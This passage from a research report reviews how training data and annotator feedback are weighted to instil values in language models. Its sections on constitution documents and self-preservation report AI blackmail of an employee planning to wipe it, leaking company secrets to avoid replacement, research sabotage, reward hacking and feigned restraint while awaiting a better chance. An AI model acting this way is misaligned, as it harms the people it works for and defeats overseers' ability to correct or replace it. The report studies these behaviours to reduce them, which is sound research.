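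The point in training at which a source appears also matters. In another version, the researchers added good documents only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. This used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout, yet the rate of misaligned choices fell to 0.9% before fine-tuning and was 9.4% afterwards. A source's share of the training text is therefore a poor guide to its influence, and a small amount of the handbook at the end may do as much as a large amount spread over the whole run.

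Adding the good documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers could afford only one training run per version, so some of this drop may be chance. It is also unclear how much the method adds to thorough fine-tuning. OLMo 2, a model of similar size released by another group, chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of the matched questions with the same prompt, slightly less often than the model trained on good examples.

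### Marking the good text instead of removing the bad

Developers may want a model to know about bad behaviour without imitating it. A model that has never read about deceptive AI would be little help to someone trying to detect it. Korbak and colleagues proposed a way to keep such text in 2023, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored pretraining text automatically for how well it matched human preferences, put one mark in front of text that scored well and another in front of text that scored badly, and trained small models on all of it. To use a model, they began the prompt with the good mark. The model then generates text $x$ with a probability proportional to

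$$P(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x),$$

so a passage that would usually earn the bad mark becomes unlikely, even though the model has learned to produce it. For simple faults such as toxic language, this reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten.

The marks that Korbak and colleagues used worked, unlike the warnings that Mayne and colleagues tested. An important difference is that Korbak and colleagues also put the mark in the prompt when they used the model. The model's behaviour then depends on the mark, as it does with web addresses, so a user who could insert the bad mark might bring back the bad behaviour. Developers would have to prevent users from typing it.

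Work on preferences in pretraining resumed in 2025 with a paper on safety by Maini and colleagues. Tice and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on some toxic text ultimately makes models safer, because they learn to recognize it. Tice and colleagues moved from marking existing text to writing new text, but they also tested a newer version of marking.

In this version, the mark is the name of a character. Developers reserve a special token for the name, write stories in which the character behaves well, and later tell the model that it is that character. Because the token appears nowhere else, the model should be able to learn from web text about treacherous AI without applying it to itself. The researchers added 28,872 such stories, about 346 million tokens, during midtraining. A model told that it was the character chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary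 text.

This is weak support for the proposal. Every model in this experiment had trained on text with most of the writing about AI removed. Removing that text reduces misaligned choices by itself, so the stories may account for only part of the improvement. It also means that nobody has yet tested whether developers could leave the bad text in, which is the proposal's main attraction. The special-token stories did much worse than the documents about high-stakes decisions, as did classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The researchers suggest that much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply an example from everyday life to a decision about its own shutdown.

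### Teaching compassion for animals

The documents about well-behaved AI closely resembled the test. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a broader value, compassion for animals. They chose it partly because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new documents easier to isolate.

The researchers wrote about 2,500 documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions consider, and claimed that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human creatures, but they never told the model to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers produced a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an AI gives a compassionate answer. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the documents and another on the pairs. Both copies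 then answered 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning. Another language model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they mentioned large-scale harm to animals that the question had left out.

The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%. But the first model learned from about 27 times as many tokens about compassion (5.12 million versus 0.19 million), because the documents were much longer and the second model learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. Matching the documents would take roughly 69,000 answers of that length. The result therefore doesn't show that documents teach values better than conversations do.

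In a second, cleaner comparison, the researchers trained another model on documents about urban density, produced in the same way. It scored 44.8% on the animal questions, while the model trained on animal welfare scored 55.7%. The animal welfare model also scored higher on a separate 15-question test of compassion for people, although its documents never mentioned humans. This suggests that it had learned something broader than opinions about animals. However, the tests are short, and nobody has checked whether the grades given by the model that scored the animal questions match those of human experts.

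Documents also had more effect when they linked compassion to AI assistants than when they discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. This fits the results on AI behaviour, where the documents described what an AI would do in the model's position. If the same holds in medicine, a chapter on how AI assistants treat patients may change a model's conduct more than a chapter on how surgeons treat them.

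Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, which seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that real names were no more persuasive than invented ones. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made their observation while looking for a good way to write documents, so settling the question would take a controlled test that attributes the same claims to different sources.

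### Documents that explain a model's principles

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this approach to give them a whole set of values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. In this report's terms, the constitution is a favoured source, and Anthropic increases its weight by generating many documents about it.

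Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect with scenarios in which a model works for a fictional company. In one, the model learns from emails that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They often included a character's reasoning and feelings as well as its actions.

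Stories helped here, although they had done little in the smaller model that Tice and colleagues trained. Both the model size and the content of the stories differed, so it isn't clear what made the stories work here. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the emphasis on a character's psychological health matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would help.

They also found that reasons mattered more than examples of the right action. They trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faced temptations much like those in the tests and did not give in. The model's average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training conversations also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, so the assistant had no decision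 of its own to make. This dataset had only 3 million tokens, but training on it lowered the rate to about 1%. Claude had rewritten the assistant's replies to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why documents help. Examples of good behaviour usually fit several principles, so a model trained on them may not learn the one its developers intended. In a deliberately trivial experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. Afterwards, the first copy also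 preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

The same method worked on a more serious problem, harmful self-preservation. The researchers wrote principles explaining why an AI shouldn't go to extremes to preserve itself. They trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on documents about these principles, then on short conversations that applied them. They tested whether each model would do harm, such as leaking company secrets, to avoid being replaced. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced misconduct nearly as much. The advantage of adding the documents may not last at larger scales, because a model trained without them could do about as well with enough conversations that spelled out the assistant's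 reasoning.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added many detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting the rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations. A medical handbook that explains why patients must give consent may therefore be a better source of values than one that only requires a signature.

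In these studies, values carried over from cheese to fashion, from animals to people, and from documents about principles to decisions in a simulated office. But good examples in pretraining did not protect Tice and colleagues' models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Kutasov and colleagues doubt that their documents would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty tests if training rewarded it for doing so. Jose and Stastny's experiment with reward hacking supports this doubt.

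### Learning to describe values without acting on them

A model might learn what the constitution says without adopting its values, as a student can learn the rules of a religion they don't follow. Much of the evidence can't rule this out. Tice and colleagues asked models to pick one of two written options, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh graded written answers. A model could do well on either test just by knowing which answer an admirable AI would give.

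The office scenarios are harder to pass in this way, because the model has to find the opportunity itself and then choose whether to act on it. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their model and found that the versions that knew more of the constitution's content blackmailed less often. They conclude that the models had internalized the content to some extent. But the versions had also trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved knowledge and conduct separately.

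Two of their other findings suggest that the values were only partly the model's own. After training, the model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, also behaved worse in a test of research sabotage when the scenario gave the AI another name. If a model's good conduct depends on the name it is given, it resembles conduct that depends on a mark in the prompt.

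Examples of good behaviour are also limited as evidence of good values. A story in which an AI passes up a chance to seize power fits an AI with good values, but it also fits one that is waiting for a better chance. If the story is equally likely under both descriptions, it isn't evidence for either. Writers can make their stories less ambiguous by following an AI through years of unused opportunities or by narrating its private thoughts, as some of Anthropic's stories do. These details make it less plausible that the AI is just waiting, but they don't guarantee that a model trained on the stories will act like an AI with good values in a situation unlike any of them.

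### Whether later training overrides the values

The evidence is mixed on whether these values last through later fine-tuning. In the experiment on animals, further training on 2,500 unrelated conversations reduced the lead from 36 percentage points to 6, with scores of 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 conversations, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh nevertheless list gains that survive fine-tuning among their main contributions, which fits their result on compassion for people but not their result on animals.

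The effects of good examples of AI behaviour lasted much better in Tice and colleagues' models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a model that was already a chat assistant, while Tice and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. But order can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a model without chat training, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced compassion. Quantity may matter more, since Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, about a thousand times as many as in the animal documents.

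The content of later training probably matters too. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and the versions that had already trained on documents about the constitution stayed ahead of the others. That reward pushed in the same direction as the documents, so a company that rewards its model mainly for finishing tasks quickly might get a different result.

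Values that resist later training are a problem if they are the wrong ones. When Tice and colleagues added examples of bad AI behaviour only at the very end of pretraining, the model still chose misaligned actions on 42.6% of matched questions after fine-tuning, compared with 33.5% for the model trained on ordinary text. When they instead spread bad examples over the whole of pretraining, the figure after fine-tuning was 20.9%. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target. But that model's misaligned choices had already begun to fall during midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples, and the researchers can't explain why. Without an explanation, developers can't reliably predict whether a bad source will do lasting harm.

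### Effects on values that the documents never mention

Training a model on one value can change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this with 66 values taken from Claude's constitution. They fine-tuned models on one value at a time, using conversations or pairs of better and worse answers, and measured how often each model acted on the other values in situations where two values conflicted. If a model acted on a value in a fraction $a$ of cases before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect was

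$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap and gives 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

Developers can't foresee training's side effects by reading their documents, because values with similar descriptions don't necessarily rise and fall together. The similarity of two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect that training on one had on the other. Comparing the model's activations when it applied each value gave correlations of up to 0.45, which is useful but far from reliable. In other research, training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A handbook chosen for its kindness could likewise make a model more willing to tell frightened patients what they want to hear.

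These experiments used conversations and answers, so documents may have different side effects. Developers should probably still test a model on values that its training never mentioned.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Weighting documents by their content assumes that the model learns from that content. Cloud and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence with a visible connection to the trait and trained a second model on the rest. The second model's preference for owls increased. Bad behaviour could pass between models in the same way. The effect depended on the two models starting from the same or nearly the same parameters.

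A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose both models begin with parameters $\theta$, and acquiring the trait moves the first model to $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. Let $J$ describe how a model's outputs on the number task change as its parameters change. The first model's outputs then differ from the second's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the second model's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the trait is

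$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

To a first approximation, imitating the first model can therefore only move the second towards the trait or leave it where it is, whatever the text is about. This calculation applies only if both models start from the same point.

This suggests having an unrelated model write the documents as a precaution. Tice and colleagues in effect did this by using models from several companies to write documents for a model trained from scratch. Kutasov and colleagues instead trained Claude Sonnet 4 on ethical advice that the same model had helped write. The advice improved the model's conduct in their tests, but those tests would miss any hidden trait they weren't designed to detect.

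The choice of model to write the documents can matter even when that model is unrelated to the one being trained. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write animal welfare documents from identical instructions and trained a Llama model on each set. Documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Llama isn't closely related to any of the three, so the cause was probably some visible difference in the writing, or chance, since there was only one training run per writer. In either case, developers need to record which model wrote each synthetic document, because they can't work it out later by judging the content.

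## Experiments that weight human judges and reward signals

Developers also choose how much weight to give the people whose judgements train a model. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues point out that three influential RLHF projects treated all feedback as coming from a single person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Newer methods estimate who is reliable, choose whom to ask, keep feedback from groups with different views separate, or rely on written principles.

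### Learning how reliable each annotator is

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model on a task while estimating the reliability of the annotators who label it. Each annotator $i$ has one number, $b_i$, between 0 and 1. The method treats a label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among the $K$ possible labels. If the model gives label $y$ the probability $P_\theta(y \mid Q)$ on question $Q$, then the annotator chooses $y$ with probability

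$$b_i\,P_\theta(y \mid Q) + \frac{1-b_i}{K}.$$

Training adjusts the model and all the $b_i$ together to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$-\sum \log\left[b_i\,P_\theta(y \mid Q) + \frac{1-b_i}{K}\right].$$

Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives probability 0.4 to the one an annotator chose. A random guess would have probability 0.25, so the label counts in the annotator's favour and raises $b_i$. A label that the model rated below 0.25 would lower it. The label also changes the model, in proportion to the probability that it wasn't a guess:

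$$\frac{b_i P_\theta}{b_i P_\theta + (1-b_i)/K}.$$

This value is 0.94 for an annotator with $b_i = 0.9$ and 0.15 for one with $b_i = 0.1$, so the model learns about six times as much from the first annotator's label, without anyone having to supply a correct answer.

The researchers tested this on Google's Flan-T5 models, with 80 to 780 million parameters, using five sets of multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and medicine. Pools of three simulated annotators supplied the labels, usually one per question. In the first pool, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. The second pool had two annotators at 90% and one at 10%, and the third had one each at 90%, 50% and 10%. The table gives the numbers the method learned for the first pool.

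| Question set | Possible labels | Annotator right 90% of the time | Annotators right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.90 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.96 | 0.26, 0.25 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.84 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.98 | 0.20, 0.03 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.28 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The method ranked the annotators correctly in all three pools of three. The rank correlations between true and learned reliability, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.87, 0.87 and 1.00. The first two were as high as possible because two annotators in each of those pools were equally reliable, and the method had to rank one above the other. Ranking three annotators is easy, but the correlations were still between 0.82 and 1.00 in pools of five and ten. With the first pool, the largest model averaged 64.4% accuracy, compared with 47.1% after ordinary training on the same labels and 70.7% after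 training on the true answers.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also used labels from real crowd workers. For one dataset, they selected the 150 workers who agreed most with reference answers about whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, the method raised the 250-million-parameter model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. With all the labels for each comment, it reached 93.5%, slightly above the 91.6% achieved by first combining the labels with Dawid and Skene's method. Choosing the best and worst workers makes reliability differ more than in an ordinary workforce. The method made almost no difference on a dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

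Whether a comment is a personal attack is partly a question of values, but the experiment counts any answer that differs from the reference answer as an error. It also measures how accurately a model classifies text, which is weak evidence of how the model would treat people.

In a further test, the researchers gave each annotator a separate number for each of three question sets. The method again beat ordinary training in every configuration.

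### Why two-way choices are a problem

The reliable annotator received a $b_i$ of only 0.28 on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics. Random guesses between two labels are right half the time, so $b_i$ should be 0.8 for someone who is right 90% of the time. A value of 0.28 describes someone who is right only 64% of the time. The researchers explain that knowledge and guessing are hardest to tell apart when there are only two labels. This matters because preference data usually consist of two-way choices.

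Even so, the largest model reached 76.5% on PIQA, close to the 77.8% it reached with true answers. Ordinary training left it at 26.3%, far below chance. The method also improved accuracy on both real datasets with two labels. Underestimating a good annotator does little harm if the estimates for bad ones fall to zero.

The method's success in identifying the good annotator on PIQA is less reassuring, because the labels alone can't explain it. Each question has two possible answers, so an annotator who is right 10% of the time is choosing the wrong answer 90% of the time rather than guessing. Two such annotators supplied two thirds of the labels, so a model that trusted them and learned the reversed answers would have fitted the labels better than one that trusted the reliable annotator. The most likely explanation is that Flan-T5 already had some common sense about physics, which made the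 reliable annotator's labels look more plausible from the start.

The effect of the learning rate supports this. When the annotators' numbers adapted slowly, the 250-million-parameter model scored 41% on PIQA, because it learned the wrong answers first. When they adapted fifty times as fast, it scored 66%. The method apparently has to estimate how reliable the annotators are before their labels overwrite what the model has already learned.

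A pretrained model's existing knowledge is a sensible guide to which annotators to trust about physics. When the subject is values, the same mechanism would favour annotators who share the views the model absorbed from its pretraining text. If that text were full of contempt for patients, the method might classify considerate annotators as unreliable, and the model would then learn little from them.

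The method's success with patterned mistakes is also weaker evidence than it looks. In one version, each annotator's wrong answers fell a fixed number of places after the correct label. PIQA has only two labels, so moving an even number of places leads back to the correct one. Under the rule as the researchers describe it, at least one of the supposedly unreliable annotators on PIQA was always right, which would explain why ordinary training scored 75.6% there. The results don't show how well the method works when most annotators share a mistaken view.

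A single comparison reveals even less than a person's whole record. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well anyone can detect a reversed choice. Suppose a choice is equally likely to have been recorded correctly or reversed, and we somehow know the true gap $d$ between the two answers' scores. The best possible guess about whether it was reversed is still wrong with probability

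$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

Annotators would prefer the worse answer 5% of the time when the gap between the answers is 3, 27% when it is 1, and 48% when it is 0.1. To find every reversed choice among 10,000, the gaps would have to be about $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2, where annotators would prefer the worse answer only about once in 10,000 times. Reversals would be hardest to notice in difficult moral choices, where the answers are close.

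Luo and colleagues nevertheless propose a weight $w$ for each comparison. If the model gives the recorded choice probability $p$, they replace $p$ with

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

The weight stays at 1 if the model agrees with the choice or contradicts it only mildly. It falls as the contradiction grows and can reach 0, at which point the method trains on the opposite choice. In a fine-tuning test with 10% to 30% of the labels deliberately reversed, the model's results did not get worse as reversals increased, and they were better than the results of ordinary training on the original labels.

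These reversals were artificial. Among real annotators, the choices that most strongly contradict the model could include sincere minority opinions, and the method might then count those opinions as support for the opposite choice.

### Reliability-weighted preference training

Combining each person's answers over many comparisons avoids some of this difficulty. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used 10,461 comparisons in which 227 real annotators, some of them experts, judged which of two replies was more helpful. Its method has four steps.

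1. Record each vote as a preference for the first reply, a preference for the second, or a tie.
2. Use Dawid and Skene's method to estimate the most probable true verdict on each pair and a reliability score for each annotator.
3. Drop the pairs whose estimated verdict is a tie.
4. Train on the rest, with more weight on pairs where reliable annotators agree.

For the last step, let $P$ be the reliability-weighted share of votes for one reply, leaving out ties. The researchers measure disagreement by the entropy $H$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote, and set the weight to

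$$\tilde s = \tfrac12\big[\tanh\big((1-H)/\lambda\big)+1\big], \qquad H = -P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

The weight multiplies the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model:

$$-\tilde s\,\log \sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method resists large changes. The two terms inside the brackets replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

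With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, while a pair that splits five equally reliable annotators three to two gets 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so the three-to-two pair still counts 58% as much as the unanimous one.

The estimated verdicts have a larger effect on the data. The new method produced ties in 29% of pairs, compared with 12% under simple averaging of votes, so many more contested pairs dropped out of training. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers kept the reliability estimates and removed the weighting, but most of it disappeared when they did the reverse.

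The trained model's behaviour improved modestly. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another language model compares replies to difficult requests, Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were sometimes much larger with SimPO, a related training method. For example, Qwen's win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 69.1% to 85.4%. These tests measure whether an automatic judge finds replies helpful, and contain no situation in which a model must give something up to follow a moral principle.

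Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a way to combine conflicting votes, not as an objectively correct answer. If annotators are split over whether a doctor should hide a diagnosis, the method may label the pair a tie and drop it. The model then learns nothing from that disagreement, so its behaviour on the subject will depend on pretraining and on what it generalizes from less disputed cases.

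Reliability scores can also be wrong because an annotator has labelled too few items. The researchers found that most of their lowest scores belonged to annotators with very few judgements. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models understand emotion, makes such estimates more stable by using a prior that annotators are usually reliable. In the simplest calculation, each person starts with the equivalent of ten correct answers and two wrong ones. Someone who then gets one of three right has an estimated accuracy of 11/15, or 73%, instead of 33%. After 100 right out of 300, the estimate is 35%, because the 300 real answers far outnumber the 12 assumed ones.

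A second dataset that Huang and colleagues used did not identify its annotators. They treated everyone listed first as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. The method still tended to help, but a score for "annotator 1" may cover many people, so nobody could use it to decide whose judgement to trust.

### Weighting people by their consistency

Annotators who hold real views should give similar answers when they see the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding inconsistent answers, or giving them less weight, when the annotator seems to have no view to report. They recommend that developers fix the question if it is confusing, and improve the way they ask if people are forming opinions on the spot.

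The evidence comes from real annotators in two datasets. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm rating, but rated the same request 0 when it was worded differently. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. Demographic and psychological characteristics did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so developers can't use them to select consistent annotators.

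Giving more weight to consistent annotators doesn't penalize dissent, but it would produce a stricter model, because the more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the rest. Part of this difference could come from the scale itself, since someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent and also has the highest possible average.

Annotators can pass the test even if they interpret "helpful" differently, and so can a person who consistently approves of mocking patients. But someone who sees good reasons on both sides may fail. One annotator gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

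Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model with these weights. They leave open whether the weights would improve one, and nobody has measured how a reward model trained this way would affect a language model's behaviour.

### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can also use reliability before they collect an answer. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* studies a system that has to decide which person, or "teacher", to ask and when asking is worth the cost. The paper describes each teacher by a reliability parameter $\beta$, as in the earlier formula, and a price per question.

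In Freedman and colleagues' simplest example, at each step the system either takes an apple, takes a banana, or asks a teacher which fruit is better. Apples are worth 8 and bananas 2, but the system can't see these values. After an expert says that apples are better, it takes apples from then on. The researchers' method, active teacher selection, tracks how probable each set of values is and plans several steps ahead. An earlier method, in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), assumed that the system already knew how reliable each teacher was, but Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate this from the teachers' answers.

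The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. A very reliable teacher, with $\beta = 50$, will almost always choose the apple whether it is worth 1 or 6 more than the banana, so the answers show only which fruit is worth more. A less reliable teacher, with $\beta = 0.3$, will choose the apple about 57% of the time if the gap is 1 and 86% of the time if the gap is 6. After many answers, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap is. That information matters when a system must weigh a large benefit to one patient against a small harm to another.

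Freedman and colleagues tested the method on recommending conferences based on simulated professors' opinions, and on evaluating vaccines with tests that differed in cost and accuracy. It did better than both a version that couldn't choose which teacher to ask and methods that asked questions for a fixed period before acting. They measured how much value the system collected, and did not train a language model.

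The teachers in Freedman and colleagues' method all have the same underlying values and differ only in how accurately they report them. The method does not cover disagreement about values, which the researchers call an open problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a joint decision.

### Reward models that keep disagreement

Developers can avoid forcing everyone into one ranking by training a separate reward model for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward model can't represent diverse preferences. It trains one for each group and then chooses the language model $\pi$ that does best for the group it serves worst:

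$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ F_u(\pi) - \beta\,D(\pi,\pi_0).$$

$F_u(\pi)$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives to the language model's answers. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ here sets its size. The target is what people value, so the method doesn't require deciding which group is correct.

Suppose 80% of patients want a full prognosis immediately, and the other 20% want the doctor to ask first how much they want to know. The two groups' reward models score the possible replies as follows.

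| Reply | Score from the 80% | Score from the 20% | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the full prognosis | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Ask first | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |

Training for the highest average would favour the full prognosis, while training for the worst-off group would favour asking first, which gives the majority 3 fewer points and the minority 5 more. If the language model could identify which group a patient belonged to, it could often give each patient the reply that group prefers.

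Worst-off training can also impose a large loss for a tiny gain. If both groups scored a third reply 6.1, it would beat asking first because the lowest score would rise by 0.1, even though each person in the majority would score it 0.9 lower. Dividing people into more groups makes this more likely, since even a very small group can decide the result.

A deeper difficulty is that comparisons don't fully determine the scores. Liu and colleagues note that preference data show only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all of a group's scores fits its choices equally well. If we add 10 to both of the minority's scores in the table, they become 11 and 16, and the majority becomes the worst-off group whichever reply the model gives. Worst-off training would then favour the full prognosis, while training on the average score would favour it with or without this change. Developers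 who train for the worst-off group therefore need a common scale for comparing how well groups are doing, which the annotators' choices can't supply.

Another option is to adjust the reward model to each annotator. Liu and colleagues describe a method that represents an annotator by a list of characteristics $v$ and each answer by a list of features $\phi$, with the score

$$r_v(x,y) = v^{\top}\Theta\,\phi(x,y).$$

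The table of numbers $\Theta$ sets how much people with each characteristic value each feature. Developers can estimate it from little data because data from one person also informs the estimates for people with similar characteristics. But this may also treat two people as wanting the same thing because they are the same age or come from the same country. Developers still have to decide what the language model should do when its answer affects several people who disagree.

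Separate reward models also have practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less computationally demanding way to combine models trained on different preferences, says that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that using several reward models takes much more computing power.

### Relying on a written text

Developers can also replace many annotators' judgements with a written set of principles. In constitutional training, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The model then chooses between pairs of answers according to the principles, and developers use these choices to train a reward model. In the original version, people still judged helpfulness, while the principles covered harmlessness.

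Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, divide a written policy into small checks. A language model estimates the probability $c_k$ that each statement about an answer is true, such as that it refuses the request or insults the user. Developers add the results to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R = R_{\text{people}} + \sum_k w_k c_k.$$

Suppose annotators scored two replies to a patient, giving a funny but cruel one 4 and a considerate one 3. If mocking the patient has a weight of −5 and the checking model is 90% sure that the first reply does so, that reply's total falls to 4 − (0.9 × 5) = −0.5. The considerate reply stays at 3, so training now favours it.

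Both designs use a language model as the judge and aim mostly to instil values that the developers have chosen. Both groups of researchers tested the trained models' answers, so they measured conduct, at least in conversation. The favoured source is easy to inspect in these designs because anyone can read the principles. Developers can also change a rule without hiring new annotators.

However, the judge still has to interpret the text, for example by deciding whether a principle of honesty and kindness allows a doctor to delay telling a patient about a fatal illness. If the judge misreads the principle, it can make the same mistake in every comparison. Developers therefore have to trust the judge's interpretation as well as the people who wrote the text.

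### When reward signals conflict

A list of principles also needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Suppose one reply to a patient scores 9 for comfort and 4 for honesty, while another scores 6 for comfort and 8 for honesty. With equal weights, the more honest reply wins 14 to 13. If comfort counts double, the more comforting one wins 22 to 20. In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one value can always make up for a low score on another.

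Under a strict ranking that puts honesty first, the second reply wins however comforting the first one is. But a reply that scored 8.1 for honesty and 0 for comfort would beat the second reply too. Developers can avoid this by setting a minimum, for example by rejecting replies that score below 7 for honesty and choosing the most comforting of the rest. The result then depends heavily on where they set the minimum.

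These rules all combine scores. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, instead trained a separate set of added parameters, called an expert, for each value and then combined the experts. They used comparisons between answers that GPT-4, not human annotators, had scored for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assigned each comparison to the value on which the two answers differed most, and gave more weight to larger differences.

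To combine the experts, the method first kept only the largest 20% of each one's changes. It then summed the experts' changes to each parameter to determine whether the parameter should go up or down. It averaged the changes in that direction, giving up to twice as much weight to experts whose changes best served their own value, and discarded changes in the opposite direction. A value can therefore lose its influence over a parameter when the other experts' changes outweigh its own, much as a minority of annotators can lose its influence over a label. A final round of training on comparisons repaired some of the damage from merging and kept the combined model close to the experts' average predictions.

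Kim and Lee report that the four values would push about 71% of the examined parameters in conflicting directions. If "conflicting" means that the four directions weren't all the same, random directions would conflict 87.5% of the time, so the values agreed more often than chance. This fits their separate finding that the overall directions were moderately similar.

The combined model did better on average than one trained on all the comparisons together. With Qwen2.5 7B, it averaged 49.0 over five benchmarks, compared with 42.3 for ordinary DPO and 46.4 for a simple average of the experts without further training. In control experiments, most of the recovery after merging came from the ordinary DPO in the final round.

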